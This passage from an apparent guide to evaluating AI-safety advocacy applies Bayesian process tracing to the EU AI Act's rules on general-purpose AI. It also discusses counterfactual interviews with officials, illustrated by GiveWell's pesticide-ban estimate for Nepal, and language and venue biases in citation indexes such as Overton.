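| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
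| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

Suppose an evaluator finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7 (about 43%), so the claim is much more credible but still more likely false than true.

The evaluator can multiply in further evidence the same way, but only if it is independent. A nonprofit's annual report and a newspaper article based on an interview with the nonprofit are close to a single piece of evidence.

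### The drafts, from 2021 to 2023

In April 2021, the Commission proposed to regulate AI systems by their intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that developers were already building more and more systems without one. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI because the law would cover only high-risk uses, according to Council minutes cited in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). Schyns obtained the minutes for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

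The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the presidency writes the Council's compromise drafts. The dates below mostly follow Wang (2025), *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that uses process tracing to explain why the rules became weaker in late 2023.

| Date | Text or event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
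|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Named, but outside the Act unless part of a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Inside the Act if it might have a high-risk use |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Inside the Act, but the Commission chooses the duties later |
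| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for makers of "foundation models" |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Some duties for GPAI models in general, more for the most powerful |

ChatGPT's release fails a hoop test as the reason general-purpose AI entered the Act, because the French draft had covered such systems six months earlier. The Council's agreed position was also nearly finished when ChatGPT came out. The release could still explain what the Parliament did in 2023.

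### Slovenia's exclusion and France's reversal

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and published its first response to the proposal, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August. The paper's examples of risk included bias in GPT-3, a general-purpose model. FLI therefore raised the subject of general-purpose AI almost four months before it appeared in the Council's first draft, so it passes the hoop test on timing.

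But Slovenia's draft mentioned GPAI in order to exclude it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that the draft said such systems have no intended purpose in the law's sense. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU, Slovenia worked from written comments by 18 member states, and any of those states could have raised the question of GPAI. If FLI did prompt the discussion, the first result was an exemption for the systems FLI was worried about.

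In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) then made detailed requests in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*. It wanted developers of GPAI to meet the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, and have an outside body assess each system before sale. FLI proposed these requirements in three new articles, 4a, 4b and 4c.

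On 13 May 2022 France circulated a draft that deleted the Slovenian exclusion and brought GPAI into the Act through three new articles, also numbered 4a, 4b and 4c (Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022)). The matching numbers look like strong evidence that FLI caused the reversal. If an evaluator had initially put the chance of that at 20%, and thought the match three times as likely if FLI had caused the reversal as if it had not, the chance would rise to 43%.

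Another FLI paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), makes the match weaker evidence for the claim. It reports that France was reviewing comments from member states and considering moving the existing article on general-purpose AI to 4a. FLI evidently knew a good deal about the Council's plans, so it may have taken the number from officials rather than officials taking it from FLI. If the match is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the probability of the claim from 20% to 23%.

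FLI copied its wording from the Council. Its definition of GPAI lists image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation in the same order and almost the same words as the Council's earlier Slovenian draft. France then moved the Slovenian passage to another part of the law and updated it, as a note in the French draft explains (Council of the EU (2022)). Anyone who compared FLI's paper only with later drafts would mistakenly credit FLI with the Council's words.

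France gave FLI part of what it wanted. The Act now covered GPAI, but companies would check their own systems instead of having an outside body do it. Wang notes that France also exempted developers who ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions. France defined GPAI by what the developer intends, whereas FLI defined it by what the system can do.

Others wanted the same reversal. FLI credits Axel Voss, a German MEP, with an earlier version of its proposal, and cites ALLAI, a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had argued that leaving GPAI out would shift the whole burden onto small companies that build on other firms' models. France similarly wanted responsibilities shared fairly along the supply chain, a natural concern for a government whose companies mostly used American models.

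The French government may not have needed much persuading. Cédric O, its secretary of state for digital affairs when France circulated the draft, said at a conference in 2022 that more regulation was needed, even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the remark to show how far O's views later changed, but it is also evidence that France had its own reasons in May 2022.

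The best independent evidence of FLI's influence is a POLITICO article from that November. According to a summary by NEWS.am, the article reported that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, called FLI pragmatic and praised its legal and technical expertise. Zenner knew the Parliament's negotiations well, but in the quoted praise he doesn't name a provision that FLI changed, and the reversal happened in the Council. The article is therefore "straw in the wind" evidence, which suggests that FLI had influence but doesn't confirm it.

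FLI very probably contributed to the debate that led to the French draft. It is much more doubtful that France would have kept the exclusion without FLI, because many others had made the same argument. In June 2022 an FLI researcher and a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties made it together in Shrishak and Uuk (2022), which makes it even harder to separate FLI's effect from that of human rights groups.

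### Delay in the Council and amendments in the Parliament

Member states discussed the French draft on 17 May 2022 (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*). They disagreed, and some said the law should not cover GPAI at all, according to the minutes that Schyns obtained. Google complained to the Commission that the draft put the whole burden on developers. Microsoft told the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on GPAI, and the American government sent a paper with similar objections.

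The Council's December position kept GPAI in the Act but left the Commission to decide, about a year and a half after the law took effect, which duties would apply. Schyns attributes the delay to lobbying. The company papers make that reading reasonable but don't establish it, because a Council split over a difficult question might have postponed the decision anyway, and the companies had asked for GPAI to be left out altogether.

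In the Parliament, the liberal group Renew proposed that the original developers of GPAI should comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Max Tegmark had asked for those rules at the hearing in March 2022. A count of preference attainment would include this as a success for FLI, although Renew's amendment was meant to spare developers the other requirements that FLI wanted. The Greens and the Left went further than FLI by proposing to treat every system with indeterminate uses as high-risk.

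### What ChatGPT changed

By March 2023 the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to classify systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. ChatGPT passes the hoop test on timing because it was released before this proposal, and the link is hard to doubt because the proposal covered systems of its kind. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter of the Act, has blamed the chatbot's arrival for "enormous time pressure" and talk of apocalyptic scenarios. The source for Mazzini's view, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, is hostile to the Act and treats FLI's open letter calling for a pause as part of the same story.

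FLI's letter can't have prompted the proposal by Benifei and Tudorache, because the press reported the proposal on 14 March and the letter is dated 22 March. The letter may have affected the following months of negotiation. A brief from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla researchers and others, which opposed any exemption for GPAI and had more than 50 signatories, may have affected them too. Its lead authors included Timnit Gebru, whose concerns centred on harms that AI was already causing.

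In June the Parliament adopted a new article on foundation models, a term Stanford researchers had introduced for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks, with independent experts involved. The Parliament largely followed Stanford's definition, which is nearly conclusive evidence that academics influenced the Act's vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they influenced the duties placed on developers. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) describes extensive contact with legislators, but most of it came after the June vote, and this too is a self-report.

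The two main investigations disagree about the Parliament's vote in June. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* concludes that lobbying by large technology companies had worked, since the Parliament dropped the idea of treating all GPAI as high-risk. Wang concludes that the Parliament resisted those companies, since it added duties that the Council's text lacked. They judge the same vote against different baselines, and each baseline suits its author's aim. The Observatory looks for corporate capture, while Wang wants to explain why small European companies later succeeded where large American ones had failed.

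### France, Germany and Italy

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable" foundation models, whose developers would face outside audits. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into it. Stanford's researchers also supported tiers. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft in effect did the same by urging member states to regulate only the most capable models. Because a safety group, a university and a software company all favoured some form of tier, the presence of one in the final Act is poor evidence that any one of them influenced it.

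France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models on 9 November, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Ten days later the three governments proposed codes of conduct instead. Wang and the Observatory both attribute the governments' position to lobbying by two start-ups, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had left the government and now opposed the rules. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating uses of AI rather than models, and the German government took the same position.

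This is better evidence than anyone has published for a safety group. It includes dated papers, access at the right time, and governments that moved in the direction the companies wanted. Still, both governments were eager to have AI industries and might have resisted even if the companies had not asked. Wang considers three reasons why the start-ups succeeded, which apply only if the companies caused the change: privileged access, the way they presented their case, and the credibility of their technical advice.

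Foundation models were still unresolved when the last round of talks began, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2023). After about 36 hours, the negotiators agreed on transparency duties for general-purpose AI models, with exceptions for open-source ones, and on further duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Observatory thought that only GPT-4 exceeded that threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result perfectly manageable.

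ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, says in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it defeated the attempt to exempt foundation models. Its campaign ran in November and December 2023, so it passes the hoop test on timing. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigned against the exemption, in *Protect the EU AI Act*. But the MEPs had voted for binding duties in June and walked out over them in early November, so a campaign that started that month can't be why they held the position, though it may have encouraged them to keep it.

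The three governments gave way, and Wang describes a strong reason that has nothing to do with campaigners. Spain's presidency was about to end, Belgium would have had only weeks to finish before the European elections, and the EU might have lost the whole law if negotiations failed. Smoking-gun evidence of ControlAI's influence would be an official in Paris, Berlin or Rome citing the campaign as a reason to compromise. ControlAI's account mentions media and public attention but no such official.

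The claim that safety groups won outside assessment of general-purpose AI models fails a hoop test, since the Act doesn't require it. FLI had asked for it in March 2022, and *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) repeated the request during the trilogues. The Parliament's version had involved independent experts, and Microsoft lobbied to remove them. They returned only later, in the Code of Practice.

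The computing threshold is a more promising place to look. Wang reports that a compromise text of 20 November set it at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure President Biden's executive order had used three weeks before. The final deal lowered it to 10²⁵, which brought in models trained with a tenth as much computing power. Safety groups would have wanted this change, and it came while most of the Parliament's other demands were being weakened. Wang treats both figures as concessions because nearly all models of the time fell below them. But somebody argued for the lower one in the last two or three weeks, and an evaluator would learn more from finding out who it was than from another count of meetings.

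### Where process tracing goes wrong

Evaluators choose their own starting probabilities. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, a sceptic correctly moves from 5% to 14% and a sympathetic funder from 50% to 75%. Publishing the ratio separately lets readers apply it to their own starting point. But the ratio is also a judgement. For the matching article numbers, it fell from 3 to 1.2 because of a single sentence in an FLI paper.

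Missing documents are a greater problem, because they are not missing at random. The Council's meetings were unlogged, and the French and Czech representations did not answer Schyns's questions. A parliamentary assistant told Schyns that assistants and advisers do the drafting, but assistants' meetings went unreported. The Observatory investigates companies and, as one would expect, published mostly company papers. Nobody seems to have searched in the same way for letters from FLI to the French presidency, so their absence from the public record is little evidence that FLI didn't write any.

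Some influence leaves few documents. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, mainly about policy in the United States. Fifteen said that companies shape which problems officials think about, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. If a safety group influences officials in the same way, an official may adopt its concerns without remembering where they came from.

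Investigators also tend to stop at the first explanation that fits the facts. In February 2023 the Observatory expected the EU to postpone its decision on GPAI, and attributed the expected delay to large American companies. By March 2024 it thought that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had been decisive. Microsoft had announced an investment in Mistral the month before, and Green MEPs asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Each explanation fitted the facts known at the time.

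A good safeguard is to decide what evidence would disprove a story and look for that first. If French officials opposed rules for foundation models before Mistral was founded in April 2023, the case for Mistral's influence is much weaker. Likewise, the case for FLI's influence is much weaker if France had decided to drop the Slovenian exclusion before March 2022. French notes on the member states' comments from that winter could show whether it had.

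## Asking officials what would have happened

The documents that would show who got the AI Act's computing threshold lowered to 10²⁵ operations may never be published, but people who took part in the talks may remember. In a counterfactual interview, an evaluator asks a decision-maker what they would have done without a particular input, such as a briefing, a paper or a draft clause.

Testimonials don't answer that question. Kai Zenner's praise for FLI, for example, gives no idea of what the Parliament would have written without it.

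Satisfaction surveys, which ask whether people valued a service, don't answer it either. Root Capital, which lends to farm businesses, sent advice by phone to macadamia farmers in Kenya. *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026) reports that more farmers were keen to recommend the service than were critical of it. But a randomized trial found no significant gain in the farmers' knowledge, and only 9% of the more than 6,000 registered farmers answered the final survey. An official can likewise enjoy a workshop, recommend it to colleagues and then write the same rule they would have written without it.

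### Designing the interview

The evaluator should choose interviewees independently of the organization's contact list, because a group will tend to suggest officials who liked its work. For the threshold, a better list would start from the jobs involved: the Spanish presidency's negotiators, the MEPs' advisers, the Commission's drafters, and the French, German and Italian diplomats. The evaluator should also report how many people refused. If the evaluator invites 20 people, eight accept and six of them credit a nonprofit, those six are 75% of the people interviewed but only 30% of those invited.

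The first question should be open-ended and not name any possible influence, for example "How did the negotiators arrive at 10²⁵?" Suppose there is a 20% chance that a nonprofit's paper influenced an official. If 30% of officials influenced by the paper would bring it up themselves, and 3% of other officials would, an unprompted mention raises the chance to 71%. If the interviewer names the paper first, perhaps 90% of influenced officials and 60% of the others will agree that it mattered, so agreement raises the chance to only 27%.

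After that, the interviewer can bring up the paper and ask when the official first saw it, what they thought beforehand and what they changed afterwards. The interviewer can then ask who else was making the same argument and what the official would have written without the paper. Finally, the interviewer can ask the official to estimate the probability that the threshold would still have fallen if they had never received the paper and everything else had been the same.

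That answer is easy to misuse, because the official gives it knowing that the threshold did fall. If the paper could only have helped, the figure is an estimate of p₀ ÷ p₁, not of p₀. In the earlier testing-clause example, p₀ was 30% and p₁ was 35%. Once the clause has passed, a perfectly informed official should therefore put the chance that it would have passed anyway at 86%. An evaluator who entered 86% as p₀, with p₁ at 35%, would conclude that the group had done serious harm.

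The wording of a question can change the answer. Suppose an interviewer asks an official, "How important was the institute's briefing to your decision to require incident reports?" The official says that it was very important and that the institute's staff were excellent. A second interviewer asks the same official where the requirement came from, without mentioning the institute. This time the official says the ministry copied it from its rules on cyberattacks. When the interviewer brings up the briefing, the official remembers that it arrived after the first draft and led the minister to cut the deadline for reports from 30 days to 15. The official adds that there was perhaps a one in three chance that the minister would have shortened it anyway.

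The official answered honestly both times. But the first question implied that the briefing had been important and left open only how important, so the institute got credit for the whole requirement instead of two-thirds of the value of a shorter deadline.

Finally, the evaluator compares the answers with drafts, calendars and emails, and with what opponents remember. A company lobbyist who fought the shorter deadline has no reason to flatter the institute, but may exaggerate its power in order to provoke a backlash. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes an established procedure of this kind that combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's analysis. Dür notes that the three may conflict and that it isn't obvious what to do when they do.

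### Hiding who is asking

Officials will find it harder to flatter an organization if they don't know the interview is about it. Evaluators of development projects have a method for this, the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP). Interviewers ask people about the main changes in their lives over a set period and what caused them. The Government Outcomes Lab explains that the method needs no control group because it relies on people's own accounts of cause and effect.

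Where possible, neither the interviewer nor the respondent knows which project the evaluation concerns. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* calls this double blindfolding rather than blinding, because either side can take the blindfold off. *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation* describes a pilot in Ethiopia and Malawi in which researchers removed the blindfolds in stages after the first interviews and used the later answers as a cross-check. 60 Decibels' *Lean QuIP* describes a lighter version that blindfolds only the respondent. The interviewer knows the company's name and reveals it after the open questions.

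A QuIP casebook listed by BetterEvaluation has studies from seven countries, including India and Britain, but the interviewees were farmers, factory workers and others the projects were meant to help. Policymakers are harder to blindfold, because an official who worked on the AI Act knows most of the groups that care about computing thresholds and will guess who is paying if only one nonprofit in the city works on the subject. The interviewer also has to disclose that there is a sponsor, and can promise to name it at the end.

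Evaluators in California have successfully interviewed policymakers without telling them exactly which issue they were studying. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation was funding a campaign for universal preschool, and the evaluators wanted to know whether the idea had caught on. They interviewed "bellwethers", meaning influential people who follow many policy issues, and told them only that the subject was education policy for children. The first question, according to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, asked which three issues were at the top of the state's agenda. Interviewers raised preschool later if the bellwether hadn't already mentioned it. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* says at least some bellwethers should have no connection to the issue.

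An evaluator could interview officials in Seoul or The Hague this way before and after a campaign on AI safety. If more of them named AI safety the second time, it would have risen on the agenda. But ChatGPT's successors could have caused that as easily as the campaign, so the evaluator would still need to ask each official what had changed their mind.

### How accurate are ratings of influence?

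Lobbying researchers usually ask the simpler question of how influential each group was. They put it to the group itself, other groups or expert observers, and call the answer attributed influence. It covers every channel, including private conversations that no register records. But Dür notes that it measures perceptions, and that such surveys generally don't reveal what a group changed. Experts may also repeat common beliefs, such as the idea that big companies are powerful, or judge a group by one famous case.

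In *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, Albareda, Braun and Fraussen (2023) asked European Commission officials how decisive key interest groups had been for the outcome of laws. They invited the officials in charge of 64 laws passed in 2015 and 2016, and used answers from 30 officials about 28 of the laws. The officials named 103 groups (a group named for several laws is counted once for each) and rated 32% as decisive to a large extent, 60% to some extent and 8% not at all.

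The researchers could compare 43 of these ratings with ratings from interest group representatives, and 31 (72%) were identical. They take this as confirmation that the officials' answers are valid. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly everyone chose one of the top two answers. The averages and spreads in the paper imply that random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 48% of the time. Officials and lobbyists can also agree because they have heard the same gossip. The study covers only groups that an official named as key, so it might miss a small nonprofit that changed one technical clause.

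Lobbyists' ratings of themselves are less reliable. Lyons, McKay and Reifler, in *Biased self-perception in an elite epistemic community*, reanalysed interviews with 776 American lobbyists about 77 policy proposals. When the outcome was one they had opposed, lobbyists still claimed in 32% of answers that their client had achieved most or all of its objectives. Some of these claims may be fair, since a lobbyist can lose the vote on a bill after getting its worst clause removed. Lobbyists with high incomes, a home in Washington or experience in Congress were the most likely to overrate their success, while those working for public interest groups tended to underrate theirs. An evaluator therefore shouldn't discount every nonprofit's account by the same amount.

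Organizations with more money also seem to have stronger reputations for influence. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 organizations and other participants in Swiss energy policy. Those with larger political budgets were rated more influential, both by themselves and by others, but policy outcomes matched their preferences less closely. Money might buy visibility, or rich organizations might take on harder fights. Either way, officials in Brussels may remember FLI, with its campaigns and open letters, more easily than a three-person group that sent them one good memo.

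### A pesticide regulator in Nepal

Nobody seems to have published interviews asking EU officials what would have happened without a particular AI safety group. It is unclear whether anyone has done so in Japan, South Korea or Singapore. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) reported on its grantees' advocacy on the AI Act, but relied on the grantees' own reflections. In Britain, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's 125 parliamentary signatories with the results of other campaigns, and takes its data on the group from ControlAI's own report, website and staff.

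A closer example comes from pesticide policy in Nepal. The Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, at the University of Edinburgh, collected data on which pesticides people there most often used to kill themselves. Nepal then banned the top two, dichlorvos and small tablets of aluminium phosphide. GiveWell, an American organization that evaluates charities for donors, had recommended the centre's first grant and was deciding whether to recommend another. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* (2021) gives a 95% chance that Nepal would not have banned these pesticides without the centre, and estimates that the bans will prevent about 380 deaths a year.

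GiveWell spoke to one Nepali regulator, Dilli Ram Sharma, who had chaired the committee that recommends bans. Sharma said that before the centre arrived, pesticide suicide had not been a major focus for Nepal and nobody knew which products caused the most deaths. Both points help estimate the baseline, but neither shows what the committee would have done without the centre. Sharma was also not a neutral witness, since he had asked for the centre's help in presenting the case to the board that made the decision, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor Michael Eddleston, June 19, 2019* (2019) describes him as the centre's partner.

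Sharma nevertheless gave the centre less credit for one ban than the 2019 notes did. The notes attribute a ban on another pesticide, triazophos, to the centre's discussions with the regulator, but Sharma later told GiveWell that Nepal had banned it because of cancer risks, unrelated to the centre's work. A witness who only wanted to please would probably not have said so. Dates also need checking. GiveWell's 2021 account places both main bans in February 2019, but according to the notes, the centre was still hoping in June of that year to begin talks about aluminium phosphide.

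The estimate depends most on how many years the centre brought the bans forward, and less on the 95%. GiveWell assumed nine years, starting from a default of ten and subtracting one because other countries were also restricting such pesticides. At 380 deaths a year, bringing the bans forward by nine years would prevent about 3,400 deaths, while two years would prevent 760. Nepal banned four other pesticides in 2019 for reasons other than suicide, so its regulators were already removing dangerous products. Asking several of them when they would have banned dichlorvos without the centre would have tested the nine-year assumption.

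In India, the centre submitted evidence to a government committee that decided on bans soon afterwards, and the centre believed its evidence had contributed to the decision. GiveWell thought those pesticides would probably have been banned anyway, because in 2016 an official review had recommended banning eighteen products and campaigners had submitted a list of about a hundred. GiveWell has also acknowledged, in writing about health programmes, that it should speak directly to government ministries more often.

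### Why officials' answers go wrong

Officials who have had free help from a nonprofit, and may want more, have a reason to overstate its influence. Evaluators can measure this by also asking about a paper that came out after the decision. If five officials out of ten say that the nonprofit's paper influenced them and three say the same of the later one, most of the apparent influence may be courtesy or confusion. Running this test in both Tokyo and Brussels would be better than assuming that officials in one city are more polite.

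Officials also like to appear independent. Dür cites earlier research in which groups claimed impact and decision-makers insisted just as firmly that nobody outside had influenced them. Courtesy leads officials to overstate a group's influence, while this bias leads them to understate it. An official may thank a nonprofit in front of its donor but deny its influence to a journalist, so an evaluator can't assume the two biases cancel out.

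Even people with no motive to mislead forget, read what they know now into what they thought then, and turn unconnected events into a story. The figure of 10²⁵ has since become a familiar part of the AI Act, so a negotiator who once resisted it may sincerely remember supporting it all along. It helps to interview people within weeks of a decision and to ask them to check their calendars first.

Many of the officials will have changed jobs by the time an evaluator interviews them. By late 2023, for example, an evaluator who asked Cédric O about France's 2022 draft would have been relying on a lobbyist for Mistral who had new reasons to tell the story a certain way. Interviewing only people still in post can also skew the account, because Dür observes that the easiest people to reach in EU research are Commission officials in Brussels, who may have a stake in a particular version of events.

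Interpreters can change an answer without meaning to, for instance by turning "it was useful to us" into "it helped us decide". The risk is greater if the interpreter works for the organization being evaluated. With the official's permission, the interviewer can record the conversation and have a second person translate the key answers.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. An official may not be free to describe closed negotiations, or may talk only anonymously, and in a small ministry even a job title can identify someone. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluator's choice of quotations. The evaluator can make this easier by publishing the questions, the number of officials invited and the full range of probabilities given in the interviews, and by letting a second evaluator read the notes in confidence.

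## Research uptake: citations and their bias by language and venue

Research uptake is the use of a piece of research by others. Citations are the most common evidence of it because anyone can check them in a reference list, unlike what someone says in an anonymous interview.

Citing research is different from using it, and research can be used without changing anyone's conclusion. Suppose a think tank estimates that an outside audit of an AI model costs €200,000, and an official in The Hague cites its paper at the end of an impact assessment. If the €200,000 went into the assessment's calculations, the official has also used the paper. But the paper changed the conclusion only if the ministry would have decided differently without it, perhaps because it had guessed €2 million and thought audits were too expensive.

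Officials also use research without citing it, and cite papers they have barely read. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes an earlier study of 885 policy documents, in which about a third of the mentions of research summarized findings and another third supported a policy claim. Readers can't tell from a supporting citation whether the official read the paper before deciding or looked for it afterwards.

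### How indexes find citations

Web of Science and Scopus are commercial databases that count citations mainly from journals their editors have selected. OpenAlex, a free database, also draws on university repositories and preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal to publish them. Google Scholar searches the web more widely and picks up many theses and reports.

Overton is the main index of citations in policy documents, which it defines broadly as documents written for or by policymakers. Overton says it holds more than 22 million of them from over 2,700 sources, including governments, international organizations and think tanks. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Overton finds citations. Its software picks out text that looks like a reference and searches Crossref, a registry of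 publications, for the title, source and year. If it finds a match, it records the work's DOI, a permanent identifier. To find citations of other policy documents, it compares the same text with the documents Overton already holds.

This method can miss a think tank's reports completely. If a report has no DOI and Overton doesn't collect documents from the think tank's website, the software can't match references to it, so its citation count stays at zero no matter how many ministries cite it.

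The indexes also differ in how much non-English work they cover. The figures below for Web of Science and OpenAlex come from *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024), those for Scopus from *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020), and those for Overton from Murat and colleagues.

| Index | Main contents | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
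| Web of Science | Selected journals | 96% |
| Scopus | Selected journals | 90% |
| OpenAlex | Journals, preprints, repositories | 75% by its own labels, 68% after correction |
| Overton | Policy documents | 67% |

There are two figures for OpenAlex because its language labels are inferred from a paper's abstract or title, which may be in English when the paper isn't. Céspedes and colleagues checked the language of the articles they could find from a sample of 6,836. Even by OpenAlex's own labels, the share of papers in Japanese is 31 times as large in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, and the share in French is four times as large. But *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) found that OpenAlex held fewer Chinese publications than Web of Science for 2016 to 2020.

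### Work in other languages and outside journals

English dominates citations even more than it dominates publishing. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, examined 88 million publications and 1.5 billion references. English's share of publications fell from 94% in 1990 to 86% in 2023, yet 98.9% of references over the whole period were to works in English. Some of this gap comes from the databases, which record fewer citation links for works in other languages and label many of them as English.

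To measure whether authors favour their own language, Pradier and colleagues use a ratio:

own-language preference = share of references to works in the author's language ÷ that language's share of all publications

Preference for citing one's own language can be measured as the share of references that go to works in that language, divided by the language's share of all publications. If half the references in papers in some language go to works in that language, which makes up 10% of all publications, the ratio is 5. Papers in English mostly cite works in English, but their ratio is unremarkable because so many publications are in English. The preference is stronger in smaller languages, which helps a French report get cited in French but not in other languages. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an estimate that fewer than 2% of citations are to works in a different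 language.

Publishing outside journals lowers citation counts in any language. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) points out that journal databases omit reports for practitioners, and so also miss those reports' citations to the articles they include. The missing works can be important. *Coverage of highly-cited documents in Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) found that Web of Science lacked 17.5% of the social science works from 2006 that Google Scholar listed as highly cited, and 11.6% of those in engineering and computer science.

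Google Scholar fills many of these gaps. It found 95% of the citations in Web of Science and many more, according to *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018). Depending on the field, 19% to 38% of the extra citations came from works in languages other than English. But the extra citing works were themselves cited much less on average, and some were master's theses, so student work can account for much of a high Google Scholar count.

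AI safety researchers also publish on forums such as LessWrong. No studies seem to have measured how many citations forum posts lose, but a post without a DOI won't appear in any index that depends on DOIs. Authors can avoid much of the loss by also posting the work as a preprint.

Even most academic papers have no citations in policy documents. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) found that only 3.9% of the publications it examined had any citation in Overton, and such citations take years to build up. A high count can also mislead, because a group's "policy citations" may come largely from other think tanks. Murat and colleagues found references to research in 31% of think tank documents but only 4.7% of government ones.

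Governments that cite policy material mostly cite government sources, often from their own country. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, analysed 1.2 million government documents with at least one reference. Government agencies produced 80% of the policy documents cited in them, international organizations produced 11%, and think tanks and all other sources produced 9%.

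### A French report, a Japanese paper and a Brussels brief

If CeSIA in Paris publishes a report in French, Overton can still pick up citations to it, because Overton finds references in French documents about as often as in English ones. A missing DOI is a bigger problem than the language, but is easy to fix. Writing the report in English would probably get it more citations, but some of the French officials it was meant for might not read it.

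A Japanese advisory paper is harder to track. Overton holds more documents from Japan than from any other country except the United States and Spain, but finds few references in them. Murat and colleagues suggest this is because many of the documents come from local governments, which may cite Japanese works in a style the software reads poorly. Suppose the software catches 20% of citations in Japanese documents and 80% in English ones. A paper cited five times would then have a 33% chance of showing no citations if the citing documents were in Japanese, compared with 0.03% if they were in English. Finding no citations to the Japanese paper is therefore very weak evidence that nobody used it.

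A policy brief for Brussels is usually in English, but its readers often write texts without bibliographies. EU laws mostly refer to other laws, so a brief could shape an article of the AI Act without being cited. Impact assessments and studies do cite research, though it isn't always clear which of them are official. The Commission's research service published Vanschoren (2025), *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, with a notice that the study doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's opinion. An index that classifies documents by publisher would count the study's references as EU citations. An evaluator who wants to know what persuaded the Commission should list such studies separately.

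### AI safety articles by country

The best recent data on AI safety research by country cover only articles in English. These figures, for 2019 to 2024, are from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*. The last column counts articles in the top 10% by citations for their year.

| Country | Articles | Citations per article | Most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 |
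| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 32.0 | under 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 26.9 | under 100 |

Articles from the four mainly English-speaking countries average more citations than those from the other four. All the articles are in English, so their language can't be the reason. Age explains part of the gap for China, whose output grew by 365% over the period, so its articles have had less time to collect citations. But output grew at nearly the same rate in Australia and Italy, and Italian articles average 25.5 citations, half the Australian figure. Researchers in English-speaking countries may do better work, know more of the people who cite them, or include a few people who wrote very famous papers.

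Europe as a whole does less badly. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Observatory credits European authors with 18% of AI safety articles and 17% of the most cited ones, compared with 30% and 44% for American authors. Neither set of figures helps much in judging a nonprofit, because the ten organizations with the most articles are universities, companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

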